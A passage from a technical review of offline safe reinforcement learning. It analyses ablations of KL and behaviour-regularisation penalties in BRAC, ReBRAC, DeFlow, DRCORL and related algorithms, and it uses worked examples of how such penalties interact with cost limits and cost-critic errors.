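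Wu and colleagues started from BEAR and changed one choice at a time, usually keeping the simpler option when it did at least as well. They first examined α, the weight on the penalty for departing from the data. BEAR treats α as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a tolerance on the policy's distance from the data. At the recommended tolerance, α kept rising throughout training because the policy almost never met the constraint. In effect, BEAR applied a large penalty without keeping the policy within the tolerance. After tuning both versions, they found that a fixed α performed modestly but consistently better.

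The next ablation varied the number of critics. BRAC can train several Q-functions and combine their estimates pessimistically in the target, because two networks are less likely than one to overestimate the same action's value. With a single Q-function, training sometimes failed to produce a good policy, as on Walker2d. Four Q-functions were only marginally better than two. BEAR and BCQ combine their critics with 75% of the weight on the lowest estimate and 25% on the highest, but taking the lower of two estimates did slightly better on every task except Hopper.

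The value penalty slightly outperformed policy regularisation in most cases, whichever distance was used, but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. Both versions penalise the actor, so the result means that adding a critic penalty to an actor penalty helps a little.

No distance was consistently better than the others, although the dual forms were harder to tune. BEAR's designers had argued for MMD because a policy should stay within the range of recorded actions without having to match their frequencies. Wu and colleagues saw no benefit from this. They suggest that noise in the behaviour policy mostly changes which states the data contain and adds little variety to the actions within a state, so staying within the range of actions is nearly the same as matching their frequencies. That explanation may not hold for DSRL because its datasets pool cautious and reckless policies that could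 act very differently in the same state.

Wu and colleagues settled each choice before moving to the next, so they compared fixed and adaptive weights only with MMD, and the result may differ for KL. Their search for α also did not include zero, so they never tested BRAC without the penalty. The closest comparison is SAC, a standard online algorithm with no penalty for leaving the data, which worked on HalfCheetah and failed on the other three tasks.

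The scores also depend on how the algorithm selects actions at test time. It draws ten actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value, which can undo part of a penalty on the actor. Wu and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in the simulator, which a purely offline user cannot do. They tested whether the critic's estimates could replace those runs and found that the estimates predicted actual performance poorly.

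### ReBRAC removes each penalty separately

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran the comparison missing from BRAC. They began with TD3+BC, a deliberately simple algorithm from 2021. Its policy outputs a single action for each state, and the penalty is the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. This penalty is closely related to KL divergence, which for two bell curves of the same width σ equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

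Their algorithm, ReBRAC, gives the two penalties separate weights. The actor maximises:

Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ (π(s) − a)²

and the critic's target is:

r + γ [ Q̄(s′, π(s′)) − β₂ (π(s′) − a′)² ]

In these formulas, a and a′ are both recorded actions. ReBRAC also includes changes unrelated to behaviour regularisation. Each network has three hidden layers, compared with two in TD3+BC, and the critic uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. For some tasks, ReBRAC uses larger training batches or a higher discount factor.

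Tarasov and colleagues tested the variants on 36 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning without costs. Eighteen are for Gym-MuJoCo running tasks, six for AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, and twelve for Adroit, where a robotic hand manipulates objects. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Each result in this table is an average over four seeds not used for tuning.

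| Variant | Gym-MuJoCo | AntMaze | Adroit | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Without actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Without critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Same weight for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| Without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| Without the extra hidden layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

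Removing the actor penalty cut the overall score by 84.2%, while removing the critic penalty cut it by 0.9%. The two objectives suggest why. The critic trains only on recorded actions. If the policy favours an unseen action in state s′, the critic penalty lowers the estimate for the recorded action that led to s′. It does not directly lower the inflated estimate for the unseen action, so an actor with no penalty of its own keeps choosing it.

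The table covers both penalties together and each one alone, but it omits a run with neither. That run is needed to calculate the interaction between the penalties and to tell whether the critic penalty achieves anything by itself. β₂ was also not retuned for the critic-only variant, and a larger value might have recovered some of the loss.

Using separate weights for the two penalties made little difference. When Tarasov and colleagues tuned a single weight for both, the overall score fell by 0.8%.

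### What the average hides

The 0.9% loss from removing the critic penalty is an average over 36 datasets, only six of which are from AntMaze. Removing the penalty lowered the score by 4.1% on AntMaze but raised it slightly on Gym-MuJoCo, which has three times the weight. A much larger effect on a single dataset could produce the same average. If the penalty added 25 points on one dataset and nothing on the other 35, removing it would lower the overall score by 0.7, which is the drop in the table.

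Removing the extra hidden layer lowers the overall score by 14.2%, but the effect varies widely between task suites. The score changes little on Gym-MuJoCo, improves slightly on Adroit and falls by 75.9% on AntMaze. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone building a robot that has to navigate.

On some datasets, removing a useful component can lower the score only slightly or not at all. In the main results, the full method scores below 2 on five of the 12 Adroit datasets, which leaves little room for a drop. On walker2d-random and antmaze-medium-diverse, the tuned value of β₂ was already zero, so the full method and the variant without a critic penalty are the same algorithm. Including these two datasets pulls the average effect towards zero.

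The 3.1-point drop on AntMaze could easily be noise. Scores on each of the two large mazes have a standard deviation of about 25 points between seeds. Based on the spreads that Tarasov and colleagues report for the full method, the difference between two AntMaze averages has a standard error of roughly 5 points. The full method itself scores 76.8 on AntMaze over ten seeds and 75.3 over four, with only the seeds changed. A critic penalty could plausibly matter more in mazes, where the reward comes only at the end and errors can accumulate over many steps, but this ablation doesn't establish that it does.

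Even the actor penalty, which matters a lot on average, is unnecessary on some data. These are the HalfCheetah results, with standard deviations over the four seeds.

| HalfCheetah dataset | Full method | Without actor penalty | Without critic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 29.9 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 4.1 | 28.1 ± 1.6 |
| medium | 65.3 ± 1.1 | 64.5 ± 0.7 | 65.7 ± 1.4 |
| medium-replay | 50.7 ± 0.6 | 38.0 ± 27.2 | 50.7 ± 0.1 |
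| full-replay | 81.9 ± 1.4 | 59.3 ± 41.3 | 81.7 ± 1.2 |
| medium-expert | 103.7 ± 3.9 | 71.6 ± 12.3 | 100.5 ± 3.1 |
| expert | 105.6 ± 1.5 | 4.3 ± 4.3 | 104.2 ± 5.9 |

Removing the actor penalty does no harm on the random dataset but destroys the policy on the expert dataset. This is probably because random behaviour includes many different actions, so the critic has been trained on something close to whatever the policy might choose. An expert repeats a narrow set of actions, and the critic must extrapolate to the rest. Tuning had already given a smaller β₁ for the random data (0.001) than for the expert data (0.01).

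The average can also mislead on the two replay datasets, which come from an agent's training history. On full-replay the mean falls from 81.9 to 59.3, but the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 41.3, as would be expected if three of the four runs scored about 80 and the fourth scored near zero. The medium-replay figures fit the same pattern. If so, the penalty prevents an occasional collapse on these datasets, and the 27.5% loss doesn't describe any individual run. For an algorithm that has to be safe, whether a run can collapse matters more than the mean.

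Layer normalisation, another part of ReBRAC, may also explain why the critic penalty adds so little. It limits how extreme a network's output can become for unfamiliar inputs, so it may already suppress the inflated estimates that a critic penalty would otherwise correct. Without it, the score falls to zero on AntMaze and the overall score falls by almost half. A researcher could test this explanation by removing the critic penalty from a version without layer normalisation, but Tarasov and colleagues changed only one part at a time.

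In one set of tests, single ReBRAC changes were added to TD3+BC instead of being removed from ReBRAC. The results for larger batches show how much a change's effect can depend on the rest of the algorithm. Larger batches help ReBRAC, whose Gym-MuJoCo score falls from 80.6 to 75.9 without them. Added alone to TD3+BC, which scores 71.8 on the same tasks when tuned, they reduce the score to 14.4.

### Fixed or adaptive weights since BRAC

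Wu and colleagues based their preference for a fixed α on tests with one distance and one kind of policy. *DeFlow* (Mu and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison with a more flexible policy. This policy first generates an action with a flow model, a network that learns from the data to turn random noise into plausible actions through a series of small steps. A second network then shifts that action by an amount Δ towards a higher estimated reward. The penalty is α‖Δ‖²/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the action. It measures distance from the flow model's action, so it keeps the policy close to what the flow model has learned from the data, including the model's mistakes.

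In the adaptive version, α is again a Lagrange multiplier, now for a budget δ on the average of ‖Δ‖²/d. The fixed version keeps α at a chosen value c. Mu and Zhang compared both versions on two simulated manipulation tasks, after offline training and again after further online training.

| Task and phase | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | c = 3 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-double, offline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 48 ± 13 |
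| cube-double, online | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 ± 3 | 89 ± 5 | 93 ± 4 |
| puzzle-3x3, offline | 0 | 0 | 7 ± 7 | 0 | 35 ± 8 | 23 ± 8 |
| puzzle-3x3, online | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Neither approach is consistently better in the offline rows. On cube-double the adaptive weight leads by four points, well within its standard deviation of 13, and on puzzle-3x3 the best fixed weight is 12 points ahead. The adaptive version has a clearer advantage when training continues online. No single value of c does well in both phases of either task, while the adaptive weight does at least reasonably well in all four rows.

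The labels on the fixed columns may also be wrong. Mu and Zhang disclose that their current code multiplies the penalty by the fixed coefficient twice, so a setting of c acts as c². They could not recover the version of the code behind the original sweep, so they can't confirm which weights it tested. If that version had the same error, the five weights were 0.0009, 0.01, 0.09, 1 and 9.

Squaring leaves only c = 1 unchanged. It also widens the gaps between settings from about threefold to about tenfold, which weakens the case against a fixed weight. On cube-double, the offline score is 44 at c = 1 and 7 at the next setting. If that next setting was really 9, the sweep tested nothing between 1 and 9, and a fixed weight of 2 or 3 might have beaten the adaptive version. The error affects only the fixed-weight results, because the adaptive version does not use the faulty code.

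With an adaptive weight, the user still has to tune the budget δ. When Mu and Zhang varied δ in a separate test on a manipulation task, the score fell from 55 at 0.0005 to 27 at 0.005 and 4 at 0.02. A fixed α instead has to suit the size of the critic's estimates. ReBRAC and DeFlow rescale those estimates to make α easier to choose, but under a cost limit the balance can shift again whenever λ changes.

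In the BRAC study, Wu and colleagues saw α climbing during BEAR's training and realised that its constraint was not working. Mu and Zhang caution that their own scores do not show whether the policy stayed within δ. An ablation of any adaptive method can distinguish a working constraint from a penalty that has merely grown large if it records both the weight and the distance the policy moved.

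## The KL term under a cost limit

The methods in the BRAC and ReBRAC studies had no cost to control, so they penalized leaving the data only to keep the policy among actions whose value the critic can estimate. Under a cost limit, the same penalty also affects safety, because a policy that stays near the data incurs similar costs. This helps if the recorded drivers were careful but hurts if they were reckless.

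Removing the KL term removes both effects, which can move cost in opposite directions. A small problem with an exact solution shows when each effect outweighs the other.

### An exact solution for one state

Take a single state with a few possible actions, and hold the critics, λ and α fixed. The policy maximises:

Σ π(a) [ Q_r(a) − λQ_c(a) ] − α Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_β(a) )

The probabilities must add up to 1. Attaching a multiplier ν to that condition and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives:

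Q_r(a) − λQ_c(a) − α [ log( π(a) / π_β(a) ) + 1 ] − ν = 0

The terms α and ν are the same for every action, so they only affect the overall scaling. Solving for π(a) leaves:

π(a) ∝ π_β(a) exp( (Q_r(a) − λQ_c(a)) / α )

The best policy therefore multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows with the critics' score for that action. When α is large, all the factors are close to 1 and the policy stays close to the behaviour policy. As α approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring action in the data. An action that never appears in the data keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

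The formula shows how the KL term protects against critic errors. Suppose one action makes up 0.1% of the data, and the critics overrate it by 1 while scoring all the others equally. Its probability rises to about 0.3% at α = 1, which is harmless, but to about 96% at α = 0.1.

To see the effect on safety, suppose there are only two actions and the critics are exact. The safe action has reward 0.5 and cost 0, and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1. The expected cost is the probability of the risky action.

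| Dataset | λ | Expected cost at α = 1 | Expected cost at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% safe actions | 0 | 0.292 | 0.974 |
| 80% safe actions | 1 | 0.132 | 0.002 |
| 80% risky actions | 0 | 0.868 | 0.998 |
| 80% risky actions | 1 | 0.708 | 0.026 |

With λ = 0, weakening the KL term raises cost on both datasets, because the policy is freer to increase reward. With λ = 1, the policy is freer to avoid risk, so the same change lowers cost by 0.13 on the mostly safe data and by 0.68 on the mostly risky data. The dataset affects the size of the change but not its direction, so knowing that a dataset is mostly safe is not enough to predict whether the KL term reduces cost.

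The direction flips at λ = 0.5, where both actions have the same score and α has no effect at all. With more than two actions, the rate at which expected cost changes as 1/α grows is:

Cov(Q_r, Q_c) − λ Var(Q_c)

Weakening the KL term raises cost whenever λ is below Cov(Q_r, Q_c) / Var(Q_c), where the covariance and variance are taken over the current policy's actions. This ratio is roughly the extra reward that comes with each extra unit of cost. On a task where riskier actions bring much more reward, λ has to be large before weakening the KL term makes the policy safer.

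These results assume an accurate cost critic. If the critic wrongly estimates a cost of zero for both actions, the λQ_c term vanishes and the results for λ = 1 become those for λ = 0. On the mostly safe data, lowering α then raises the true cost from 0.292 to 0.974. The estimated cost stays at zero, so a Lagrange multiplier would not increase, and only the KL term constrains the policy. An ablation on tasks where the cost critic is accurate can therefore understate how much the KL term contributes to safety on other tasks.

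### When the multiplier adapts

The table holds λ fixed, but many algorithms adjust it until the policy meets the limit. Suppose the limit κ is 0.1 and λ settles where the expected cost is exactly 0.1. On the mostly safe data, λ is then about 1.31 at α = 1 and 0.58 at α = 0.1. On the mostly risky data, it is about 4.08 at α = 1 and 0.86 at α = 0.1.

Cost is 0.1 in all four cases, and because there are only two actions, reward is the same too. In an ablation that reported only reward and cost, α would appear to make no difference, even though λ has to be seven times as large in one case as in another. If the algorithm caps λ below the value it needs, or if training ends before λ reaches that value, the run with the heavier KL term will violate the limit. Recording λ alongside reward and cost would show how much the multiplier is offsetting the KL term.

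A hard tolerance on the divergence is stricter than a penalty. A policy that takes the risky action 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.04 from the mostly safe data and 1.15 from the mostly risky data. If the tolerance ε is 1, no policy can satisfy both the cost limit and the tolerance on the mostly risky data, whatever the value of λ.

### How DRCORL stays near the data

In the NeurIPS paper *Don't Trade Off Safety*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine a KL term with a cost limit in an algorithm called Diffusion-Regularized Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning (DRCORL). Their earlier preprint, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), sets out the method, its proofs and its ablations.

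The algorithm first learns the behaviour policy with a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to recorded actions, and a network learns to predict that noise from the state and the noisy action. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. The model can represent a mix of slow and fast drivers, which a cloned policy that models actions with a single bell curve cannot.

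Generating an action this way takes at least ten or so steps, which is slow for a robot that has to react. DRCORL therefore uses the diffusion model only during training, to regularise a simpler policy that has one bell curve per state. The penalty is D_KL(π ‖ μ), where μ is the diffusion model's version of π_β. If the bell curve has a fixed width σ and centre m(s), an action is a = m(s) + σz, with z random, and the gradient of the penalty is:

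∇_θ D_KL = − E[ ∇_a log μ(a|s) · ∇_θ a ]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. The score, ∇_a log μ(a|s), points in the direction in which actions become more common in the data. A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate the score up to scaling, so DRCORL can push each of the policy's actions towards the data without calculating any action's probability or sampling from the diffusion model.

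Researchers call this version the reverse KL and D_KL(π_β ‖ π) the forward KL. The difference matters when the policy is simpler than the data. With the same slow and fast drivers, a single bell curve spreads over both groups under the forward KL but can settle on one group under the reverse KL. Which group it settles on depends on the critics and on where training starts.

### How DRCORL balances reward and cost

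Guo and colleagues use two objectives instead of a multiplier. Writing α for their weight 1/β, they are:

Reward: E[Q_r(s, a)] − α D_KL(π ‖ μ)

Cost: −E[Q_c(s, a)] − α D_KL(π ‖ μ)

The algorithm follows the gradient of the reward objective, g_r, when the estimated cost is well below the limit, and the gradient of the cost objective, g_c, when it is well above. Within a band around the limit, it combines the two gradients. The band starts at 20% on either side of the limit and shrinks to zero during training.

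If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, DRCORL averages them. If they are further apart, it first removes from each one the component that opposes the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c, and likewise for g_c⁺

For example, let g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.25, 0.25), which improves reward but leaves cost unchanged to a first approximation. After the correction, the average is (0.25, 0.5), which improves both.

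The KL term is part of both objectives, so it still keeps the policy close to the data when cost is above the limit. In that case DRCORL ignores reward, and the best policy in a single state is π(a) ∝ π_β(a) exp(−Q_c(a)/α). In the two-action example with mostly risky data, that policy still has an expected cost of 0.595 at α = 1, but only about 0.0002 at α = 0.1. With a Lagrange multiplier, λ would keep rising until the cost penalty outweighed the KL term. DRCORL's cost objective has no such weight, so a KL term that is too heavy can hold the policy above the limit indefinitely.

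Sharing the KL term also affects how often the gradients appear to conflict. The term adds the same push towards the data to both g_r and g_c. If that push is large enough, the angle between g_r and g_c is below 90 degrees even when reward and cost pull in opposite directions, and the correction never takes effect. Setting α to zero in DRCORL would therefore change how it balances reward and cost, as well as how far the policy is from the data.

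### A bound on cost near the behaviour policy

The preprint also includes a guarantee for policies that stay near the data. If the divergence between π and π_β is at most ε_dist in both directions, then:

V_c(π) ≤ V_c(π_β) + (c_max + γ ε_adv) √(2ε_dist) / (1 − γ)²

V_c(π) is the policy's expected discounted cost, and c_max is the largest possible cost of a single step. ε_adv is the largest amount, over all states, by which the behaviour policy's actions are worse than the new policy's under the new policy's true cost function.

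The bound is very loose for realistic values. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and c_max = 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. But at a divergence of 0.01, the bound allows an increase of more than 1,400, even if ε_adv is zero. The allowed increase falls below 100 only if the divergence is under 0.00005.

The bound is also relative to the behaviour policy, which may be unsafe. On the preprint's four tasks, a policy cloned from the whole dataset far exceeds the cost limit of 10, while DRCORL stays within it. Each table cell lists normalised reward, then normalised cost.

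| Task | Clone of the whole dataset | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.99 / 4.36 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.98 / 19.04 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.78 / 5.38 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

Staying close to the average behaviour in these datasets cannot explain the low costs in the right-hand column. The policy may be imitating the slower part of the data, but even an exact copy of the slower half would have a divergence of 0.69, which is far too large for the bound to be useful. The cost objective probably accounts for most of the difference, with the KL term keeping the policy to actions found in the data as it slows down. This remains a guess until someone tests the two effects separately.

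The preprint's other theorem, which bounds both the loss of reward and the violation of the cost limit, doesn't settle the question either. Guo and colleagues drop the KL term from the proof because including it leaves the policy update without a simple formula. The algorithm in their experiments includes the KL penalty, so their convergence theory doesn't describe it.

### What the DRCORL ablations tested

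The preprint has two ablations. In one, Guo and colleagues train DRCORL at cost limits of 10, 20 and 30. They write that it stays within the limit each time, and that COptiDICE does too but earns less reward. The conference slides identify the task as HalfCheetahVelocity and also plot BCQ-Lag and CPQ. This sweep tests whether the full method adapts to different limits, but it doesn't show which part makes that possible, since every run includes all the parts.

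The other ablation varies the KL term's weight, which Guo and colleagues write as 1/β. They compare three schedules for β as a function of the epoch t, where an epoch is a fixed block of training.

| Schedule | β | α = 1/β at epoch 1 | α at epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.02 | 50 | 50 |
| Square root | 0.01√t | 100 | 20 |
| Linear | 0.01t + 0.04 | 20 | 3.4 |

Guo and colleagues report that the square-root schedule gave the highest reward with good stability. They show training curves but no final scores, and do not state the number of random seeds.

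Starting with a heavy KL term and then loosening it makes sense because the critics are least reliable early on. But these three schedules differ in overall level as well as shape. By epoch 25, the constant schedule's α is 2.5 times that of the square-root schedule and almost 15 times that of the linear one. The constant schedule may have done worse simply because its weight of 50 is too high. A sweep over several constant values would show whether the best one matches the square-root schedule. If it does, changing the weight during training adds nothing.

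Neither the preprint nor the conference slides include a variant that sets the KL weight to zero. They also don't include one that keeps the KL term but replaces the diffusion model with a simpler clone, which would test whether the more expressive model matters.

The slides also report a broader comparison of DRCORL with eight other methods on 11 tasks. DRCORL stays within the cost limit on all 11. BC-Safe, the clone trained only on safe trajectories, stays within it on seven, and DRCORL earns more reward on five of those seven and less on two. These are good results for the complete algorithm. Guo and colleagues add that it performs well with the same hyperparameters across tasks, so they did not need to retune the KL weight for each one.

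Such rankings can depend on how well a baseline is run, as the comparison with CDT, the sequence model, shows. In the preprint, which used CDT's default settings, CDT had a normalised cost of 6.04 on AntVelocity and 3.65 on HalfCheetahVelocity. In the slides, those figures are 0.97 and 0.61, while DRCORL's are unchanged. With the new figures, CDT is safe on both tasks and earns slightly more reward than DRCORL, which reverses their order without any change to DRCORL's components.

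### What removing the KL term from DRCORL would involve

Setting α to zero might not be enough to show whether the KL term matters. DRCORL first trains its policy to imitate the diffusion model, and only then starts to improve it with the critics. The preprint lists 2,050 gradient updates for DRCORL, compared with at least 100,000 for every other method. A policy that begins as a clone and takes so few steps may stay near the data without any penalty, which could be mistaken for evidence that the KL term is unnecessary.

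A more informative experiment would remove the KL term, train for longer, and record the policy's divergence from the diffusion model at the end of each run. If divergence and cost both rose, the KL term would have been keeping cost down. If divergence rose but cost fell, as in the λ = 1 rows of the two-action table, the term would have been holding the policy near unsafe data. Testing all four combinations, with and without the KL term and the cost objective, would show whether the KL term's effect depends on the cost objective in the way the one-state solution predicts.

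### A driving study that removes the penalty

Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did set the weight to zero, although their problem has no cost limit. Their system drives a simulated car using only camera images, choosing among 4,096 short trajectories at each step. Collisions and leaving the road or route incur a reward of −10 and end the episode, so harm carries a fixed penalty instead of being subject to a limit.

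Their regulariser also differs from DRCORL's, because it does not pull the policy towards the behaviour policy. The offline data comes from imitation-trained driving models with added noise, and these often crash. For each state, Noguchi and Yamamoto instead construct a "pseudo-expert" action by interpolating between trajectories that human drivers followed nearby. They then add this penalty to the actor's loss:

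−α log π(a_E | s)

Here a_E is the pseudo-expert's action. The expression equals α times the forward KL divergence from a policy that always chooses a_E to the learned policy π.

Noguchi and Yamamoto tested five weights, keeping the dataset and reward fixed. Route completion is the average percentage of the planned route that the car covers in 137 ordinary driving scenes. Collision rate is the percentage of episodes that end in a collision in a separate set of 20 dangerous scenes, where another vehicle cuts across, approaches head-on or blocks the lane.

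| α | Route completion, ordinary scenes | Collision rate, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| 0.4 | 55.3% | 35.9% |
| 1.0 | 45.6% | 48.8% |

Without the penalty, the car covers less than half as much of its route as at α = 0.1 and collides nearly three times as often. Noguchi and Yamamoto attribute this to unstable updates and to out-of-distribution actions whose value the critic overestimates. They started training from an imitation model, and the same network trained only by imitation completes 34.1% of its routes and has a collision rate of 65.9%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty therefore seems to have made the policy worse than its starting point, which supports their explanation, although they did not measure the critic's errors directly.

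Training at α = 0 still pushed the policy somewhat towards the pseudo-expert, because the reward includes a bonus for recorded actions close to the expert's. Noguchi and Yamamoto ablated that bonus separately, with α at 0.2. Without it, route completion fell from 46.5% to 26.5% and the collision rate rose from 28.1% to 33.0%. The bonus therefore mainly affects progress, while the penalty affects both progress and safety. No run removes both, so their interaction is unknown.

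The collision rate climbs to 48.8% at α = 1, the other end of the sweep. A plausible reason is that the simulator adds dangerous vehicles that the human drivers never faced, so an expert trajectory that was safe in the original recording may lead straight into one. But training on the pseudo-expert penalty alone, which is the limit of a very large α, gives a lower collision rate of 38.2%. Either the relationship isn't as simple as the five rows suggest or some of the differences are due to chance. The results don't include a measure of variation between training runs, so only the gap between zero and the other weights is large enough to take seriously.

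### Choosing what the policy should stay near

Noguchi and Yamamoto also replaced the pseudo-expert with the behaviour policy, which is closer to what most algorithms in this field do. This version had the lowest collision rate of all on the dangerous scenes, 17.9%, compared with 29.9% for the pseudo-expert version. But it completed only 16.0% of its routes, compared with 52.8%, and crashed in 69.3% of the ordinary scenes, compared with 51.1%. They call it overly conservative, which fits its low collision rate on the dangerous scenes and its low completion rate, but not its high crash rate in the ordinary ones. They also don't specify in their results which data mixture it used, so the two versions may differ in more than the target of the penalty.

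Changing the dataset had about as large an effect as removing the penalty. With α fixed at 0.2 and the pseudo-expert unchanged, the collision rate on dangerous scenes was 28.1% after training on a mixture of mildly and heavily noisy driving by one imitation model, 69.4% after training on the heavily noisy driving alone, and 74.2% after training on random actions. The policies trained on the last two datasets completed more of their routes (70.9% and 67.0%, compared with 46.5% for the mixture), so the dataset largely determined the balance between progress and safety. The sweep over α used the mixture, which had the best combined score of the 21 datasets that Noguchi and Yamamoto tried. On other data, the best α and the effect of removing the penalty could both differ.

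The two-action example shows how much the target matters. At λ = 1 and α = 1, changing the data from mostly risky to mostly safe cuts expected cost from 0.708 to 0.132, with the same critics and the same two weights. Offline datasets often contain far more unsafe behaviour than safe behaviour, or very little that is both safe and rewarding. Regularising towards such a dataset pulls the policy towards the most common behaviour, even when that behaviour is unacceptable. Some algorithms therefore reshape the data before training, for instance by using a generative model to produce new transitions with low cost and high reward.

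A KL term towards the original dataset keeps the policy near actions for which the critics have real training examples. Changing the target can remove this benefit, because a pseudo-expert's action may never appear in the offline data and a synthetic transition may be physically impossible. The policy can then stay close to its target while taking actions for which the cost critic's estimates are unreliable. An ablation that swaps one target for another should therefore measure the critic's accuracy on the new policy's actions, as well as the policy's reward and cost.

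Other algorithms use the diffusion model as the policy without changing the data, and add a penalty for actions that the cost critic rates as risky. Imitation is meant to prevent out-of-distribution actions, while the penalty is meant to prevent dangerous actions that are in the data. In practice the two terms conflict, because imitation raises the probability of those dangerous actions and the penalty lowers it. On mostly risky data at α = 1, the policy still takes the risky action 71% of the time with λ = 1 and an exact cost critic. Testing whether the two terms work together as intended would require varying the imitation weight and the cost penalty jointly, because the right value of each depends on the other.

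### KL to the previous policy is a different term

Many reinforcement learning algorithms contain a KL term that has nothing to do with a dataset. It penalises the distance between the new policy and the policy from the previous round of training, so that no single update is too large. Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), an online safe algorithm from 2022, is an example. Its solution for one state looks almost identical to the one above:

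π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp( (Q_r(a) − λQ_c(a)) / α )

The difference is that π_old changes after every round. If the critics' scores stay the same, the factors multiply, and after n rounds the policy is:

π_n(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp( n (Q_r(a) − λQ_c(a)) / α )

Ten rounds at α = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at α = 0.1. With λ = 0 and the mostly safe policy as the starting point, the expected cost is 0.292 after one round and 0.974 after ten, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. A KL term to the behaviour policy would keep the expected cost at 0.292 however long training lasts.

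Removing the KL term from an online algorithm such as CVPO tests whether smaller policy updates make training more stable. An online agent can correct its critics with new experience after each update, so the result is weak evidence about whether an offline policy needs to stay near its dataset.

The two terms are easy to confuse, even within one paper. In the convergence proof for DRCORL, Guo and colleagues drop the KL term to the behaviour policy and use an update that multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(ηQ/(1 − γ)), where η is the step size. This is the CVPO form with (1 − γ)/η in place of α. They separately assume that the policy never moves far from the behaviour policy, but nothing in the update enforces this.

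## Parts of the cost critic

When a cost critic underestimates cost, a KL term may be the only thing that keeps the policy from choosing high-cost actions. Several algorithms are designed to prevent the underestimate, either by adding terms to the critic's training objective or by giving the critic more examples of constraint violations.

### Why the size of a cost estimate matters

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) explains why bias does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Maximising reward only requires ranking policies correctly. If the reward critic overrates every policy by 50, or doubles every estimate, the best policy still ranks first. Cost has to stay below a fixed limit, so the algorithm needs accurate cost estimates as well as a correct ranking.

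The argument applies only to errors shared by all actions. A reward critic that overrates a single unseen action by 50 still distorts the policy's choice. A shared error in the cost critic is also harmless while the policy chooses among actions by Q_r − λQ_c, because it shifts every score by the same amount. The error causes harm when the algorithm compares estimated cost with κ to update λ.

Suppose κ is 10, and a policy trained with multiplier λ has a true cost of 20/(1 + λ). With accurate estimates, λ settles at 1. The table shows what happens when every estimate of episode cost is off by a fixed amount.

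| Error in the cost estimate | λ settles at | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | no value (keeps growing) | falls towards 0 |
| +4 | 2.33 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| −4 | 0.43 | 14 |
| −10 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, suppose λ starts at 1 and the step size η is 0.05. The true cost is 10 but the estimate is 0, so the first update halves λ. The policy becomes riskier, but its estimated cost stays under the limit, so the next two updates lower λ to 0.17 and then 0.02. By then the true cost is 19.5, but the estimate is 9.5, which is still under the limit, so λ keeps falling.

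An error of this size is easy to make. Spread over a 1,000-step episode, an underestimate of 10 is only 0.01 per step.

### How CPQ raises the cost of unfamiliar actions

Xu, Zhan and Zhu designed CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning, 2022) to counter underestimates where the data are thin. It trains the cost critic by minimising:

E[ (Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, a′))² ] − ω E[ Q_c(s, ã) ]

The squared term is ordinary critic training on recorded transitions. In the ω term, ã is an action that a generative model of the dataset classifies as out-of-distribution. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss raises the estimated cost of these actions, and ω controls how strongly.

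CPQ then uses the cost critic to filter the reward critic's target:

r + γ · 1[ Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ′ ] · Q_r(s′, a′)

The factor 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and κ′ is the cost limit converted to the critic's discounted scale. Suppose accelerating at an amber light has an estimated future reward of 10 and an estimated cost of 6, and κ′ is 4. CPQ counts the future reward as zero, so accelerating no longer adds to the estimated reward of the earlier actions that led to the light. CPQ has no multiplier that a biased estimate could drive to zero. But if the critic underestimates the cost as 3, the action meets the condition and CPQ counts the full reward of 10.

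Overestimating costs also causes problems. A neural network that learns to give unseen actions high costs may also raise its estimates for similar recorded actions. If those estimates exceed κ′, CPQ sets the future reward of safe actions to zero, which could explain its overly cautious policies on the driving tasks. The filter also depends on future reward being positive. If Q_r(s′, a′) is −5, replacing it with zero makes the unsafe action look better.

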